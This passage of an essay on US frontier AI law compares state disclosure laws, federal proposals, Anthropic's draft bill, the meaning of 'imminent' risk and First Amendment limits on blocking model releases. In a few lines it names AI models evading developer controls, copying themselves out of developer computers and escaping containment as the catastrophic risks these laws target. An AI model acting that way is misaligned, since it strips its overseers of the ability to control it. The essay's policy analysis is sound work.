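The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose facts and lets buyers judge for themselves. Disclosure is a weaker safeguard for AI, because people who read an alarming report about a biology model can't avoid an epidemic the way investors who read an alarming prospectus can avoid buying the shares.

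The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewritten law has no such prohibition, and its maximum fines are $1 million and $3 million. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York also dropped a requirement for independent audits after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced.

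Illinois has enacted a law that requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts. They examine the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted report. An audit could expose a company that promised to test for weapon-making skills and then skipped the tests, but it could not stop a company from releasing a model that failed them.

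Most of the Illinois law takes effect a year earlier, in January 2027, but the duty to publish a safety framework also does not begin until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The maximum penalty is $3 million per violation (Carahsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). In the earlier example, skipping the tests saved the developer an average of $27 million, nine times that maximum. Even if the state were certain to detect the skipped tests, testing would not be worthwhile for the developer unless the state could count many separate violations.

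Enforcement before any harm has occurred is nonetheless easiest to justify under these laws. A company that lies about its safety tests has done something wrong whether or not its model is dangerous, so the state can fine it without relying on a contested estimate of risk. The reports will also give legislators better evidence if they later want to regulate the danger itself.

### Federal proposals in 2026

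As of 4 December 2026, no federal law required developers to evaluate a model's risks before releasing it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published that day, described this gap. Several members of Congress were already working on other bills.

The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Large developers would have to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents. The very largest would also have to hire independent verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department, which could write and update the detailed rules.

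Senate negotiators have discussed a stronger power that would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have.

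Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed her own framework. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a response from the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that a federal law would have to replace the state laws because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. The FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft would also override state laws on AI. Overriding state laws may be a reasonable exchange for a strong federal law, but it could leave the public less protected if the federal trigger were nearly impossible to meet.

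Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would let a court block a model only if there were a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of great harm. The Future of Life Institute's proposal would instead require independent testing before anyone used or deployed the AI systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

The table compares these proposals with the state laws and with both versions of SB 1047. It leaves out Cantwell's framework.

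| Law or proposal | Trigger | Likelihood of harm | Closeness to harm | Fault | Who decides | Sanction or consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Inadequate safety plan, or a release that is too risky | "Unreasonable risk" | None for fines | Falling short of a reasonable standard | A court, if the attorney general sues | Fine of up to 10% of development cost, then 30% |
| SB 1047, as vetoed | Lack of reasonable care, or a release that is too risky | "Unreasonable risk" | None for injunctions; harm or an imminent threat for fines | Lack of reasonable care | A court, if the attorney general sues | Injunction, or a fine of up to 10% of computing cost, then 30% |
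| California, SB 53 | Missing or false disclosure, unreported incident, or broken framework | None | None | None, but reasonable statements in good faith are excused | A court, if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Mostly as in California | None | None | Mostly none | A court, if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
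| Illinois, SB 315 | Mostly as in California, plus a missing audit | None | None | Mostly none | The state, with reports from independent auditors | Up to $3 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act | Training above 10²⁶ operations brings duties to disclose and, for the largest developers, to hire verifiers | None for these duties | None for these duties | None for these duties | Commerce, with licensed verifiers | Federal oversight |
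| Senate draft | A model that the government judges unsafe | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | The government, then a court if the company objects | Blocked release |
| Anthropic's draft | Possible harm to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from three listed causes | "Foreseeable" | "Imminent" | None for blocking | A federal court, if Commerce asks | Blocked release or use |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Use or deployment of a covered system | None for testing | None for testing | None for testing | Independent testers assess the risk | Testing, and a ban on the most dangerous systems |

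Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for developers who ignore it, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The other proposals in this section don't depend mainly on prison. Sanders's ban would need to define the forbidden conduct much more clearly than a disclosure law does.

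### What "imminent" means for an unreleased model

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have to report an "imminent enumerated risk" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Commerce would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

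Suppose the developer with the weapon-capable model plans to publish its weights on Monday. An attack that killed 10,000 people would pass the threshold of 50, but an attacker might need a year or more to get the materials and learn the laboratory work. "Imminent risk" could mean that the deaths have to be imminent, in which case Commerce will probably lose. It could also mean that only the risk has to be imminent, and Commerce can then argue that the public becomes exposed on Monday, when the developer permanently gives up control.

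The evaluator would face the same ambiguity before Commerce heard about the model. If it thought the deaths were too far off, it might conclude that it had nothing to report. An evaluator that finished on Friday evening could also meet the 72-hour deadline by reporting on Monday evening, when the weights would already be public.

The word "imminent" causes the most trouble with biological weapons and works better for the draft's other two dangers. Criminals could use a new hacking model within hours of its release, and a model that was already copying itself out of the developer's computers would be an emergency under any definition of the word.

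The draft's other adjective, "foreseeable", doesn't set a minimum probability of harm. An attack with a 0.4% chance each year, as in the earlier invented example, is foreseeable in the ordinary sense. But a judge who required harm to be highly probable, as the Illinois court did in the chemical waste case, would refuse to block the model.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the thresholds by saying they came from California law. The 50-person and $1 billion figures do match SB 53, but there they mainly determine which risks a company must plan for and write about. In Anthropic's draft they limit the government's power to stop a model, so a high threshold does more damage. California's definition also uses "material" where the draft, as Politico described it, uses "imminent". A risk can therefore be serious enough to require a published plan in California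 but too distant to justify an order under Anthropic's wording.

### The backlash and Anthropic's reply

Safety advocates objected to how hard it would be to get an order blocking a model. Under the draft, a judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not also tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Calvin thought the draft would probably make court orders against frontier models harder to get than they are under existing law, because it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks.

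Another concern was that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, objected that Commerce could not update the standards even though the bill would override many state laws. Hashim still thought parts of the draft were better than the FRONTIER Act, including the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

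Cimino replied that Anthropic wanted courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent dangers at work or from chemicals. He argued that the power to halt a model was substantial and that the law should guard against abuse, but he agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government could never use the power when needed. He said it was probably time to re-evaluate the harm thresholds, and promised to revise the language on overriding state laws.

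In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) rejects the comparison with workplace safety because a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down before arguing about it in court. He thinks it already did so in practice with Claude Fable 5, but in an ad hoc way that damaged relations with allies. He would prefer a formal procedure with a quick court challenge.

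Workplace law offers a better definition of "imminent" than Anthropic's draft. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm "immediately or before the imminence of such danger can be eliminated" through ordinary enforcement. The second half of that test covers harm that the government could no longer prevent if it waited. Ordinary enforcement can't retrieve published weights, so under this definition Commerce could act before publication even if an attack was a year away.

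Anthropic's fear of abuse is reasonable, since an administration could use a blocking power to punish a company it disliked. But a judge can guard against this even if the law doesn't require an attack to be imminent. Congress could let the Commerce Department impose a hold for a week or two, make the hold expire unless a judge extended it, and tell the judge to weigh the harm on both sides. If Commerce was wrong, the developer would lose a little time.

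Anthropic's position has also changed less than the technology has. In August 2024, Anthropic wrote that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once the industry's practices were better established. Its bill came just over two years later and still relied on the condition Anthropic had proposed in its first letter on SB 1047, an imminent risk.

On 7 December 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged mistakes in how the company had handled the draft. He said some congressional offices had asked for language, but his team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document, which he had not read. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he considered the language on overriding state laws too broad but said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed. He also planned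 to lobby in person for state and federal rules.

### Free speech and the power to block a model

Any American law that lets the government block a model could face a free speech challenge under the First Amendment, because a model is software and its output is mostly text.

In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. Federal judges sided with him because programmers use source code to exchange ideas, but the decisions are not binding precedent. Later courts have paid more attention to what a program does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the code's function matters when the government seeks to regulate it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

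*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. Engineers read and discuss algorithms, but weights are billions of numbers that only a machine can use, so nobody can express an idea by reciting them. This distinction would help a government that wanted to stop a developer from publishing weights. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, and a company could argue that the weights exist to produce language, which people have a right to read.

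If a court did treat a model as speech, an order blocking its release could be a prior restraint, meaning a ban imposed before the speech is published. Courts presume such bans are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Nixon administration asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Court refused. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Anthropic could argue that its requirement of an imminent risk is close to what the Constitution would demand anyway.

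The standard is easier to meet if a court treats the law as a licensing system rather than as censorship. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that such a system needs: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. These safeguards come partly from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required a film censor either to approve a film promptly or to go to court itself. Anthropic's draft fits that approach because Commerce would have to ask a judge for an order. The Senate draft fits less well because the government would block the model and leave the company to sue.

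Safety tests might avoid the strictest review if they examined what a model can do, such as breaking into a computer, without penalising particular views in its output. Tests for biological weapons are harder to classify, because the dangerous capability consists largely of giving instructions. For those tests, the government would probably need to show that its rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

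A government defending an AI law that applies before any harm has occurred could rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court allowed the government to forbid Americans from training terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think the decision would help a government trying to prevent AI-assisted biological weapons more than one trying to prevent loss of control of AI, a risk judges may find too abstract. But a developer publishing model weights usually has no particular terrorist in mind, unlike the people in *Holder*, who knew which groups they wanted to help.

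The closest precedent for blocking dangerous technical information is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop it. Judge Robert Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but he granted an injunction partly because the article might help a medium-sized country build such a bomb faster, which is an argument about uplift.

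Even so, the case gives the government only limited help with AI. Warren already knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, and a statute specifically covered nuclear secrets. No higher court ruled on his decision. About six months after the injunction, a Madison newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. An order against one AI developer would be just as pointless once another had published the weights of a similar model.
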